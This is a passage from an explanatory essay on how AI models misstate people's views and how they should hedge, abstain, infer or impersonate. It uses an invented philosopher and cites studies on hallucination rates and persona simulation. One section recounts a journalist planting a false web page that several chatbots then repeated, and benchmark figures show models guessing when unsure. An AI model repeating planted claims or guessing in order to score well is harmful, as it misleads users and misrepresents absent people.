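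Databases also mix up people who share a name. Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) examined four computer systems researchers whom models rarely recognised despite their many citations. The citation database OpenAlex had credited three of them with the work of namesakes in other fields, such as chemistry and medicine. An assistant that relied on such a profile could attribute a chemist's claims to a computer scientist even if it read the profile correctly.

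A model can also easily mistake pages about two people with the same name for sources that disagree about one person. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) introduces a test that mixes ambiguous names with irrelevant documents and misinformation, because each calls for a different response. The model should discard a false page, but if two pages conflict because they are about different people, it should keep both and say who is who.

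Models report outdated views for a different reason. An opinion that drew attention years ago may appear in hundreds of documents, and a later change of mind in only one or two. Even if both are in the training text, the old view has far more influence on the weights. Li and Shi's results for 258 news events from 2021 to 2023 fit this explanation. Peak readership was a much better predictor of whether models recognised an event than how long interest lasted. Li and Shi suggest that a peak in attention produces many documents, while a long period of modest interest adds few. Their study didn't cover revised opinions, so it is only indirect evidence. A direct test would count how often models still report the earlier views of people who have publicly changed their minds.

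Second-hand accounts of a person's views can outnumber the person's own statements. Kalai and colleagues note that base models can repeat errors in their training text, and that post-training reduces some of these, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Post-training is probably less likely to fix a misreading of one philosopher, since few people would notice it. If ten bloggers wrote that Brandt thinks machines can never be conscious, and only her article said otherwise, a model could learn the bloggers' version.

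A model can also credit people with positions they only describe. Philosophers often set out an opposing argument as strongly as they can before replying to it. Suppose Brandt's article includes the sentence "A system that reports pain should get the benefit of the doubt," and the previous page explains that this is her opponents' view. Retrieval systems often split documents into short passages (Chiang and Lee's were 100 words long), so the model may receive the sentence without the explanation. Gemini made this kind of mistake about SVT and Orbán. Research on this error seems scarce, even though it is one of the most likely ways to misread a careful writer.

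### What retrieval fixes and what it adds

Retrieval can correct errors caused by outdated views and second-hand accounts, but only if the system searches. Perhaps a familiar name makes a model less likely to search, just as it made Claude 3.5 Haiku less likely to decline to answer.

Brzezinka tested whether a familiarity signal could be used to decide, before the model answers, when it should abstain or search. The signal performed about as well as other checks run before the answer, but checks on the finished answer predicted errors better on average.

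A search engine can also return the same lopsided coverage that distorted the training text. New York Times technology columnist Kevin Roose's account of a disturbing conversation with Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, went viral. When he later asked chatbots about himself, their answers were critical and sometimes hostile. In an excerpt published by Longreads, he concludes that they had learned to associate his name with the demise of a prominent chatbot. That is his interpretation, but it would be a natural result of so many articles about one episode. In The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024), he looked into how to improve his reputation with them. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told him that chatbots are "highly suggestible".

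When little has been written about someone, a single page can be enough to mislead a model. In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, published a false article on his personal website that named him the best hot-dog eater among tech journalists. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that the site doesn't get much traffic. Within a day, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI summaries in Google Search were repeating the claim, and Claude was the only one that wasn't.

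This was one test of one silly claim, so it doesn't show how often planted claims succeed. Germain also picked a topic on which there was probably nothing to contradict him. But there is similarly little to contradict a false claim about a scholar's view on a question she has barely discussed. If the only page that mentions both Brandt and AI rights is a hostile blog post, an assistant that searches for her opinion will probably find that post, whether or not the blogger has read her work.

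Germain published his false claim about eating hot dogs on his own website, so a rule of trusting what people publish about themselves would have made things worse. The rule works much better for opinions, because people are usually the best source on what they think, even if they are a poor source on their own abilities. An assistant therefore has to consider both who wrote a page and what kind of claim it is using the page to support.

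## What should a model say when the sources are few, old or contradictory?

Once an assistant has judged how reliable its sources are, it has to decide how much to say. It can answer without qualification, hedge, or abstain by saying that it doesn't know. The right choice depends on how likely the answer is to be correct and how much harm a wrong one would do.

### When answering is worth the risk

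Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for tests that makes the bet explicit. A correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Here t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1, which the test states in its instructions. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better only when its expected score, p − t(1 − p)/(1 − t), is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > t(1 − p), and cancelling the shared −pt term leaves p > t. A model should therefore answer only when its confidence, p, is above the threshold, t.

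With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) If a model is 60% sure that Ada Brandt holds some view, its expected score for saying so is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. If it is 90% sure, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer.

Most tests in effect set t, the confidence a model needs before it should answer, at zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". Even with retrieval, a model graded this way gains by guessing whenever its search doesn't find enough to answer the question.

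For a claim about a person, the threshold t should be L/(1 + L), where a wrong answer does L times as much harm as a right answer does good. Getting the year of Brandt's article wrong is a nuisance, so L might be 1 and t 0.5. Wrongly telling a conference organiser that Brandt once defended racist hiring could lose her an invitation or a friendship. If that is 19 times as bad as a correct answer is useful, t is 0.95. Most of the harm falls on Brandt, who isn't in the conversation, so a developer that tunes its model only on users' satisfaction will probably set the threshold too low.

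Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty for an error would reflect real harm, but they call this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. That is a fair point about a general benchmark, but a developer could still use a cruder rule, such as a higher confidence threshold for any claim that would damage a named person if it were false. Even this rule shouldn't apply automatically. If a minister really has defended torture, the public benefits a lot from knowing, and a model that avoided every unflattering claim would mostly protect the powerful.

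The rule also assumes that the model can estimate p accurately, and a familiar name is a poor guide to p, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about Andrej Karpathy showed. A long answer can also fail a threshold of 0.75 even if each claim in it passes. If an answer makes five independent claims about Brandt, each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is only 59%.

The best response is often to make a weaker claim. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a model should give the most useful response in which its confidence is above a threshold t. A model that is 60% sure Brandt called machine consciousness impossible may be 95% sure she doubted that the systems of 2018 were conscious. It can then report her doubt and leave out the stronger claim.

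### How often current models guess

The latest figures on guessing come from AA-Omniscience, a test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis says the current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions, which models must answer without tools such as web search. The test covers general knowledge rather than knowledge about people, but it still shows how readily a model makes something up when it doesn't know the answer.

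The hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, its headline number, is easy to misread. It is defined as wrong answers divided by the sum of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. A DeepLearning.AI article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, instead explained it as wrong answers divided by total answers, and reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Those can't both be shares of the same total, because they add up to more than 100%. The model failed to answer 46% of the questions correctly, and 88% of those responses were wrong answers, so it gave wrong answers to about 40% of all the questions.

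The table shows the same conversion for four models tested on v1.1, using figures from that page and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The published net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it can be used to work out Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy and Claude Fable 5.1's hallucination rate. The last column shows how the same answers would score if 3 points were deducted for each wrong one, as they are when t is 0.75.

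| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Net score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 46 | 42 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 54 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 | about 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | 22% | 46 | about 2 |

Fable 5.1 was right more often than any of the other models and wrong on 22% of the questions, so its hallucination rate of 69% doesn't mean that most of what it says is false. It gave about 20 more right answers per hundred questions than Argon and about 20 more wrong ones, so the two are level on the published score, which penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one. With a penalty of 3, Argon is far ahead. The last column only rescores the answers the models gave, and a model that knew about the heavier penalty might abstain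 more.

The penalty for wrong answers can determine whether a new model is an improvement. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that on the test's earlier version, Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of questions right, up from 65.4% for Fable 5. Its wrong answers rose by about as much, from roughly 22% to 24% of all questions, so the net score didn't change. For someone asking about trivia, the two models are about equally useful. If each error counted three times as much, the newer model would be slightly worse.

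A model can guess less without becoming less accurate. On the earlier version of the test, OpenAI's hallucination rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, and accuracy didn't drop (Artificial Analysis, 2026). When the test launched in November 2025, frontier models had net scores only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that by mid-November 2026 the two most accurate models were newer ones, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. However, a ranking by accuracy doesn't show how often they guess.

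### Useful and empty hedges

A model can hedge instead of giving a flat answer or saying "I don't know." A useful hedge includes the source of the claim, the source's age, and what the model looked for and didn't find. For example, "In her 2018 article, the only one I found on the subject, Brandt argued that no existing AI system was conscious" includes most of this in one sentence, so the reader knows what to check and why the claim might be out of date.

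"Brandt's views are complex and may have evolved, so it's best to consult her work directly" would be equally true of nearly any living author, and it doesn't help readers decide whether to believe the rest of the answer. A quick way to spot an empty hedge like this is to swap in another person's name and see whether anything needs to change.

Numbers can be just as unhelpful. Kalai and colleagues give the deliberately absurd example of a model that is "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday. A figure such as "70% confident" is more sensible, but it doesn't show whether the model is unsure what Brandt's article says or unsure whether she still agrees with it. The difference matters to the user because reading the article would help only in the first case.

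In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) compared how decisive models sounded with how consistently they gave the same answer when asked repeatedly, and found that the two largely failed to match. Ordinary prompts asking models to express uncertainty helped only a little, while prompts modelled on how people reflect on their own thinking improved the match by up to 61%. But a model can be consistently wrong. If it had absorbed ten bloggers' misreading of Brandt, it might repeat the misreading every time, and wording that matched its consistency would then state the error without a hedge.

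Readers can also misjudge how reliable an answer is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people models' answers with explanations and asked how likely the answers were to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they saw the default explanations, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no better. Their estimates became more accurate when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence. This is a reason to keep answers short when sources on a person are few, since three fluent paragraphs based on one interview will seem better founded than they are.

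The wording of a hedge may matter too. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions. First-person hedges made participants less likely to agree with an AI search engine's answers and more accurate overall. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. The impersonal form is also ambiguous when it describes a person's views. "It is not clear what Brandt thinks" could mean that the model found little or that Brandt writes obscurely, which would be a criticism of her.

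These experiments used factual questions with known answers, and models that are now old. None of the research here tested whether readers react the same way to a hedge about someone's opinion, though there is no obvious reason they would handle such hedges better.

### Wikipedia's rules for living people

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have dealt with a similar problem for two decades. In late 2005 the journalist John Seigenthaler revealed that his Wikipedia article had for months falsely linked him to the Kennedy assassinations. The site adopted its policy on biographies of living persons soon afterwards. Its central rule is that editors must remove contentious material about a living person "immediately and without waiting for discussion" if it has no source or a poor one, whether the material is negative, positive or neutral. The burden of proof is on whoever wants to include it.

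Several further rules bear on people's views:

- Editors may not use self-published sources, such as personal blogs, for claims about a living person, unless that person wrote them.
- They may use what people publish about themselves, but not if it is unduly self-serving or makes claims about others.
- If a well-known person faces an allegation that several reliable sources have documented, it belongs in the article even if the person dislikes it. Otherwise editors should leave it out.
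- Editors should watch for loops, in which a newspaper repeats a claim from Wikipedia and an editor then cites the newspaper as proof.

Most of this also works well for language models. An assistant following the self-publication rules could have cited Brandt's own blog for her opinions and rejected both Thomas Germain's boast about hot dogs and the hostile blogger's account of Brandt. The warning about loops matters more for chatbots, because their output can end up on web pages that other chatbots then retrieve.

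The removal rule is harder to transfer to an assistant's replies. Readers of a biography won't notice a missing paragraph, but a user who asks "Did Brandt say that people who believe in AI consciousness are mentally ill?" will notice if the assistant ignores the question, and may take its silence as a yes. If the only source is the hostile blog post, the assistant should say that it found the claim in one critic's post, which doesn't quote her, and nowhere in her own work. The user already knows about the allegation, so discussing it does little extra damage. If the user had only asked what Brandt thinks about AI, mentioning the allegation would spread it, so the assistant should follow Wikipedia's rule and leave it out.

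Wikipedia can also decline to have an article about someone obscure, while an assistant gets questions about anyone. Wikipedia's articles are public, with a full edit history, so the subject can read them, and editors argue over what counts as contentious. A chatbot makes the same judgment in seconds and in private, so Brandt can't see what it says about her or remove it. If anything, these differences are a reason to apply the sourcing rules more strictly in a chat than in an encyclopedia.

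### Four answers about Ada Brandt

The table gives a suitable answer for each of four kinds of record. The second is a hypothetical record in which Brandt never gave her 2025 interview. The third is one in which she did, and a newspaper reported a month later that she had told a conference no machine would ever be conscious.

| Record | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Did Brandt think in 2018 that any AI system was conscious? | No. In her article that year she wrote that "no AI system in existence today is conscious." |
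| Dated | Does Brandt think today's AI systems are conscious? | In 2018 she argued that no AI system of the time was conscious. I found nothing she has said about newer ones, so I don't know whether she would say the same today. |
| Contradictory | Does Brandt think AI could ever be conscious? | The sources disagree. In a 2025 interview she said she was "less sure about the systems still to come." A month later a newspaper reported, without quoting her, that she had told a conference no machine would ever be conscious. The interview has her own words, so I'd give it more weight, but she may have changed her mind. |
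| Empty | Does Brandt support legal rights for AI? | I searched her publications and interviews and found no statement on this. Her article is about whether AI systems are conscious, which is a separate question. |

The first answer has no hedge because the question was about 2018. Her opinion may have changed since, but a warning about that would only make a well-supported answer look uncertain.

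The second gives the date at the start. If a model wrote "Brandt argues that AI systems are not conscious" and added a caveat about its sources two paragraphs later, many readers would get the wrong impression, and anyone who copied only the first sentence would spread that impression.

Before calling a record contradictory, a model should check that the sources are about the same person, the same question and the same time. One of Brandt's statements from 2018 and 2025 is about existing systems and the other is about future ones, so the difference between them doesn't show a change of mind. If the sources do conflict, the model should not average them into a claim that neither supports, such as "Brandt is moderately sceptical about future AI". It also should not automatically prefer the newest source. Here the later one is a reporter's paraphrase, and reporters tend to shorten what people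 say.

The last answer is a weaker claim than "Brandt has never discussed this," because it means only that a search found nothing. A model could justify the stronger claim only if it had seen everything she has published or said in public. An assistant that hasn't searched should say only that it isn't aware of any statement, though it would do better to search first.

### The cost of saying too little

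Kalai and colleagues' rule gives abstention a score of zero, as if it cost nothing. For a test that is a convenient choice, but a user who came with a question and leaves without an answer has lost something. If abstaining costs A points, and a wrong answer costs L, answering pays when:

p > (L − A)/(1 + L)

With L = 3 and no penalty for abstaining, the threshold is 0.75. If a model loses half a point for abstaining, the threshold drops to 0.625, and a model that is 70% sure should now answer. Gemini 4 Argon's very low error rate looks less impressive when abstaining is penalized, since it gave no answer or only a partial one to about half the questions.

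When a model won't describe someone, that person bears some of the harm. If developers made models abstain whenever they were unsure of a name, Li and Shi's results suggest that Nobel laureates would hardly be affected, while scholars like Brandt would often be left out of answers about their own subject. A student who asked who had written about AI consciousness would hear about the same few famous people, cite them, and make them slightly more famous. The loss might also be uneven among lesser-known authors, given the gaps by race and gender that Berman and colleagues found. Crude caution can affect famous people too, as it did when Brzezinka reduced Gemma's familiarity signal.

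When a model has low confidence about a little-known person's views, that is usually a reason to search rather than refuse. One article is enough to support a sentence about what Brandt argued in 2018, though not a summary of her philosophy. With the article in front of it, the model can be almost certain of that sentence, so the sentence would meet even a confidence threshold of 0.95.

Hedging everything is risky because readers can't tell a verified quotation from a guess when both carry the same warning, and they will learn to skip the warning. The line under many chat windows saying that the assistant can make mistakes has this problem, since the conference organiser can't use it to work out which sentence about Brandt to doubt.

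## Can a model infer what someone thinks about a question they have never addressed?

A model can usually do better than chance at this, but often not by much. It does best when it has many of the person's own answers on related subjects, and few living thinkers have left that many answers on subjects close to the question a user asks.

A model can infer someone's view in two ways. It can start from the person's group, such as their party, religion or profession, and assume they think what the group tends to think. Or it can start from the person's other stated views and work out what would fit with them. To infer Ada Brandt's view on legal rights for AI, a model could start from what philosophers like her usually think or from her 2018 article.

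### Guessing from groups and from other opinions

*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) tested predictions based on demographics and on earlier votes, using data from Debate.org, a website where people argued about topics from euthanasia to chess and users voted for the side they agreed with. Nine small open models predicted the latest fifth of each user's votes, for 5,775 users. Depending on the test, the models received no information about the user, a demographic profile, the user's earlier votes (16 on average), or both. The researchers left out earlier votes on questions that nearly repeated a test question.

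The table gives the average macro F1 score, which weights "agree" and "disagree" equally, so a model can't score well by always choosing the more common answer. Random guessing scores about 50.

| Topic | Nothing | Profile | Earlier votes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 50.5 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 57.8 |
| Philosophy | 50.7 | 57.7 | 57.9 | 59.4 |
| Politics | 50.1 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 58.5 |
| Religion | 50.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 | 65.7 |
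| Sports | 46.4 | 48.4 | 52.3 | 51.8 |

Profiles and earlier votes were about equally useful overall, and using both was only slightly better than using either alone. Profiles did relatively well on politics and religion, but they included the user's political and religious outlooks, which are views rather than demographic facts. Earlier votes helped more on sports.

Even the best model, Microsoft's Phi-4, scored only 63.5 with both kinds of information. Larger models would probably do better. Malone and colleagues didn't test people on the same task, so it's unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the models and how much from the unpredictability of Debate.org's users.

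One of their examples shows how a model can distort the evidence for an inference. The profile described a user as agnostic. The model reasonably guessed that this user would reject the claim that the universe needs a God to explain it, but its reasoning cited "the user's established atheism". If the user were a named person, this would misattribute a view to them, even though the conclusion was plausible.

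When models predict Americans' political views, they rely mostly on party affiliation. For a draft paper, *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) gave models profiles of more than 17,000 people who had answered a 2021 election survey, and had the models predict each person's answers to 30 policy questions. The best model, Claude 3 Haiku, got 72% right. By the draft's figures, always giving the majority's answer would have scored about 57%, so Haiku avoided about a third of the errors that method would have made. GPT-5 mini, a newer model, got 70.5%.

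Shor and colleagues then compared how strongly each characteristic predicted the real answers with how strongly it predicted the models' answers. The models relied heavily on party and used the other characteristics much less accurately. They also exaggerate party positions, which is a problem for placement. They typically did worse on Republicans. GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimates of support for a policy had a median error of about 10 percentage points among Democrats and 29 among Republicans.

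GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers also depended on the order of the facts in the prompt. When it was given the same information about 200 people in 100 random orders, its estimate of the share who would limit abortion to cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. The model is long obsolete, and newer ones may be steadier. But if reordering a biography can change a model's guess about someone, the guess is weak evidence of what that person thinks.

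Models' reported confidence sometimes helped identify which answers were right. Google's Gemma 3 12B reported high confidence in about a third of its answers, and 83% of those were right. GPT-5 mini reported high confidence in 89% of its answers, but only 72% of those were right, so its confidence did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Simulating particular people

Researchers can give a model far more than a survey profile. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their lives and opinions. Given each interview, a model then answered survey questions as that person. In the original 2024 results, its accuracy was 85%, compared with about 70% for simulations based only on demographics. *Identity from the Outside*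 (2026) points out that these figures are relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later.

Suppose a participant answers ten questions and repeats eight of the answers two weeks later. A simulation matches six of the original ten. Its plain accuracy is 6/10, or 60%, but its relative accuracy is 6/8, or 75%. Relative accuracy fairly adjusts for people's inconsistency, but it doesn't mean that the simulation got 75% of the answers right. The simulation might have matched the six by giving the most popular answer every time, without using any information about the participant.

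Park and colleagues have since revised the study, using Claude Opus 5.5. The relative figures in the table are plain accuracy divided by 79.5%, the rate at which participants repeated their own answers. The last column shows how much of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and that 79.5% each method closes.

| Basis for the answer | Plain accuracy | Relative accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
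|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The demographic simulations had a relative accuracy of 76%, only slightly better than giving everyone the same answers would have achieved. The interviews did add information about individuals. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview questions, but in the interviews participants still happened to state the answer to about one scored question in ten, and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten.

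When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1%. The remaining fifth still covered a wide range of topics, so a short record might be enough if it is that broad. The result may not hold for a scholar who has published thousands of pages on one subject.

A larger test gave much less encouraging results. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins", which are models prompted to answer as particular people, in 19 new studies. These measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a particular article. The twins came from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of people's answers to more than 500 questions. In an earlier test on that dataset, the twins had a relative accuracy of 88%.

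Each twin, a language model given more than 500 of one person's answers, was scored by how close its answers were to that person's. If the person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin scored 83%. On average, the twins scored 74.8%. Models given only demographics scored 74.6%, models given no personal information scored 73.4%, and random answers scored 62.9%. The 500-plus answers therefore improved accuracy by 1.4 points over no personal information.

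The twins' answers distinguished between people somewhat better. The correlation between their answers and the real ones, calculated for each outcome, averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics and 0.08 for no personal information. Correlation can improve even when accuracy doesn't. If two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control as 2 and 4 out of 7, a demographic model might predict 3 for both, while their twins predict 3 and 5. Each prediction is one point off, but only the twins' predictions put the two people in the right order.

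The twins' answers were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. They were also more accepting of hiring algorithms than those people's answers were. Anyone using a model to infer a scholar's views on AI could therefore easily mistake the model's default opinion for hers.

In the revised study by Park and colleagues, by contrast, the best simulations agreed with the person more often (73% of the time) than with a generic simulation (64%). These simulations used a much newer model than the GPT-4.1 behind most of Peng and colleagues' results, and they answered a standard attitude survey instead of questions about new situations. Both differences probably matter, though Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro without much improvement. Park and colleagues' interviews did not improve predictions of what people would do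 in games with real money, so knowing someone's attitudes seems to help mainly with predicting other attitudes.

Later work mostly supports relying on the person's own answers. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) simulated chief financial officers who regularly answer a survey about how optimistic they are. The simulations worked best with an officer's previous answers and predicted first-time respondents only weakly. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) used existing survey data to build simulations of individuals that were about as accurate as published ones based on custom interviews and surveys, so the answers needn't come from an interview designed for the purpose. But *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which predicted personality scores from people's writing, found that models' predictions often stayed close to the population average, and warns that a low average error doesn't show that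 a model has captured an individual.

### The Dennett experiment

These studies used ordinary people and mostly multiple-choice questions. The experiment with Daniel Dennett is closer to the case of a scholar with a large public record. *Limits and risks of GPT-3 applications*, by Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel, describes a "digital replica" of Dennett developed in consultation with him. According to Vice, the researchers asked his permission first.

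In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, 425 participants tried to pick Dennett's real answer from five options for each of ten questions. The other four answers came from a version of GPT-3 trained on his works, and the researchers hadn't selected its best attempts.

The 25 experts correctly identified Dennett's answer 51% of the time, which was better than the 20% expected from guessing but well below the 80% the researchers had predicted. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while ordinary participants scored close to chance. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

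The experts picked Dennett's own answer 51% of the time and split their other choices among four machine answers. An average machine answer therefore got about 12%, less than a quarter of Dennett's share, so the 51% doesn't mean that the model was nearly as convincing as Dennett. The experiment also wasn't a Turing test, since nobody could ask the model a follow-up question.

More importantly, the participants were judging whether an answer sounded like Dennett, not whether it stated his view. Some of the model's answers expressed positions unlike his, and an expert could pick one of those for its style over an accurate but dull summary. The result is good evidence that a model trained on someone's work can imitate them, but weak evidence that it can report what they think.

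The questions also covered subjects that Dennett had written about for decades, so they didn't test how well a model could infer a view he had never stated. On a new question, even an expert would have had little besides his style and general outlook to judge by. But part of the design would work well for such a test. Researchers could record a model's answer, ask the living subject the same question, rewrite both answers in the same plain style, and have someone compare the positions.

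### Whether to offer an inference

The case for offering inferences is that users want them, often for good reasons. A student who asks what Brandt's 2018 article implies for AI rights is asking an ordinary philosophical question. If the assistant says only that Brandt hasn't discussed it, the student will probably make the inference anyway, perhaps without having read the article. The studies of individuals also show that people's opinions are consistent enough for one to be evidence about another. A philosopher's article should be better evidence than a vote on Debate.org because it gives reasons, and a reader can check what else those reasons imply.

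People often hold unusual combinations of views, which makes it hard to infer one view from the others. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) found in American survey data that 44.5% of self-described liberals and conservatives held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side. Well-known thinkers may be even harder to predict, since holding an unexpected view can help someone become well known.

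Models have had trouble representing people who hold a view unusual for their political leaning, even when told about the view. Liu and colleagues asked models to write statements as, for example, a liberal who supports higher military spending. When the assigned political view fit the person's leaning, 92.5% of the statements matched it. When it didn't fit, 76% matched, and the models sometimes wrote the stereotypical opinion instead. The models were from the era of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and current ones probably follow such instructions better. But inferring an unstated view is harder, because the model isn't told where the person disagrees with others of the same leaning.

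People may also repeat a guess without saying that it is one. For example, an assistant tells a conference organiser that Brandt would probably oppose legal rights for AI. The organiser writes to a colleague that Brandt opposes them, and the colleague puts this in the programme notes. The next assistant to search for Brandt's opinion finds the notes, which look like evidence of her view.

These objections are strong against a bare prediction, even one with "probably" in it. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. The best model in Shor and colleagues' draft was right 72% of the time on common polling questions when given each person's party. A model has much less reason to be confident about Brandt's view on AI rights.

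The objections are weaker against a conditional inference, which tells the user what would follow from Brandt's stated views if she also accepted another premise, such as that rights require consciousness. She may not accept that premise. Companies have legal rights without being conscious, so she could deny that AI systems are conscious and still want the law to give them some rights. She is also "less sure about the systems still to come", so she might want protections in place before anyone builds them.

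A good answer would be: "As far as I can find, Brandt hasn't addressed legal rights for AI, but her 2018 article would count against rights for the systems of that time if she thinks rights require consciousness." The sentence contains both the inference and the admission that she hasn't addressed the question, so anyone who copies it copies both. The assistant could add the other possibilities if the user wants more detail.

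The assistant should not infer Brandt's opinion from her group. If a survey found that most philosophers opposed AI rights, the assistant could report that as a fact about philosophers, but using it to guess Brandt's opinion would assume that she agrees with most of her colleagues. If the user insists on a best guess, the assistant can say that her article gives a weak reason to expect her to be opposed. A figure such as "65% likely" would add nothing, since nobody has measured how often models are right about people like her.

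### Answering in the person's own voice

The hardest case is when a user asks the model to play Ada Brandt and then asks about AI rights. "I oppose legal rights for AI" reads like a direct quote, but she never said it. It is also hard to label the answer as an inference while speaking as Brandt, because repeatedly explaining that the real Brandt hasn't addressed the question would weaken the impersonation.

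People can find such imitations convincing. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, took questions from 30 episodes of the BBC debate programme *Question Time* and had ChatGPT answer them as the people who had appeared on it. A representative sample of 948 people in the UK rated the imitations as more authentic, coherent and relevant than the real answers. They rated real answers as less authentic when the researchers attributed them to the wrong speaker, so they weren't simply accepting any answer with a name attached.

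Participants judged about half of the imitations to differ in content from what the person had said, and only about a third to be similar. An imitation's similarity to the real answer was almost unrelated to how authentic it seemed. The comparison favoured ChatGPT because the real speakers were improvising on television. A different answer also isn't necessarily one the speaker would reject. Still, readers can't be relied on to notice when an imitation gets someone's position wrong. The real speakers also used phrases like "I think" far more often, so the imitations made people sound more certain than they had been.

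The Dennett researchers warned against using such models to counterfeit people. Dennett had agreed to be imitated for the experiment, but most people whom chatbots imitate have not consented to it. Even with consent, an imitation can be wrong about what the person thinks.

An obvious parody does little harm, because nobody takes it as a report. For a serious question, an assistant should answer in the third person by default. If a user wants to rehearse an interview with Brandt, the assistant can play her on subjects she has discussed, keep close to what she said, and step out of the role when the user asks about AI rights, even though this spoils the rehearsal a little. If the user only wants someone to argue with, the assistant can instead play an unnamed philosopher who accepts the reasoning in Brandt's 2018 article and holds whatever opinion on AI rights the user likes.

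## How should a model place one person's position among others'?

A model should compare people on one question at a time and name the people it is comparing, because labels such as "moderate" and "outlier" depend on the question and on who is in the comparison.

### The parts of a placement

A placement has five parts: the question at issue, the dimension along which people differ, the comparison group, the date, and the evidence for each person. Comparing Ada Brandt with three more invented thinkers shows how much each part matters.

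| Thinker | AI systems of the time | Future AI systems | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Brandt | Not conscious (2018) | "Less sure" about these (2025) | One article, one interview |
| Peter Okoro | Not conscious (2015, 2024) | No machine can ever be conscious (2015, 2024) | Three books, many interviews |
| Ingrid Falk | Some are probably conscious (2025) | More will be (2025) | A dozen articles |
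| Marta Ibarra | Not conscious (2025) | Some probably will be (2025) | One recorded lecture |

Falk is the outlier if the question is whether the AI systems of the time were conscious, because the other three said no. If the question is whether future systems could be conscious, Okoro is the outlier, being the only one who rules it out, and Brandt could pass for a moderate.

The dimension matters because "sceptic" can mean someone who thinks machine consciousness is unlikely or someone who doubts that we can know. Okoro is the most sceptical of the four in the first sense but the least in the second, in which Brandt is probably the most sceptical.

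Changing the comparison group can reverse a person's label even if their view stays the same. Among these four, Brandt is more sceptical about future systems than Falk, but she would be the least sceptical person at a conference of biologists who all think consciousness requires a living body.

A model can easily overlook the dates of the statements it compares. Nothing on record by 2019 distinguished Brandt's position from Okoro's. Her 2025 interview does, though she may have held the same view all along. Her 2018 claim and Falk's 2025 claim could both be true, despite seeming to contradict each other, because they are about systems built seven years apart. A model would be inventing a disagreement if it wrote that Brandt and Falk differ on whether today's AI is conscious.

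Finally, a placement is no more reliable than the weakest evidence the model has about any of the people being compared. For example, "Falk and Ibarra both expect conscious machines" relies on a single lecture for Ibarra's view. It would be much less reliable if the model had only a critic's summary of that lecture.

### Turning comparisons into scores

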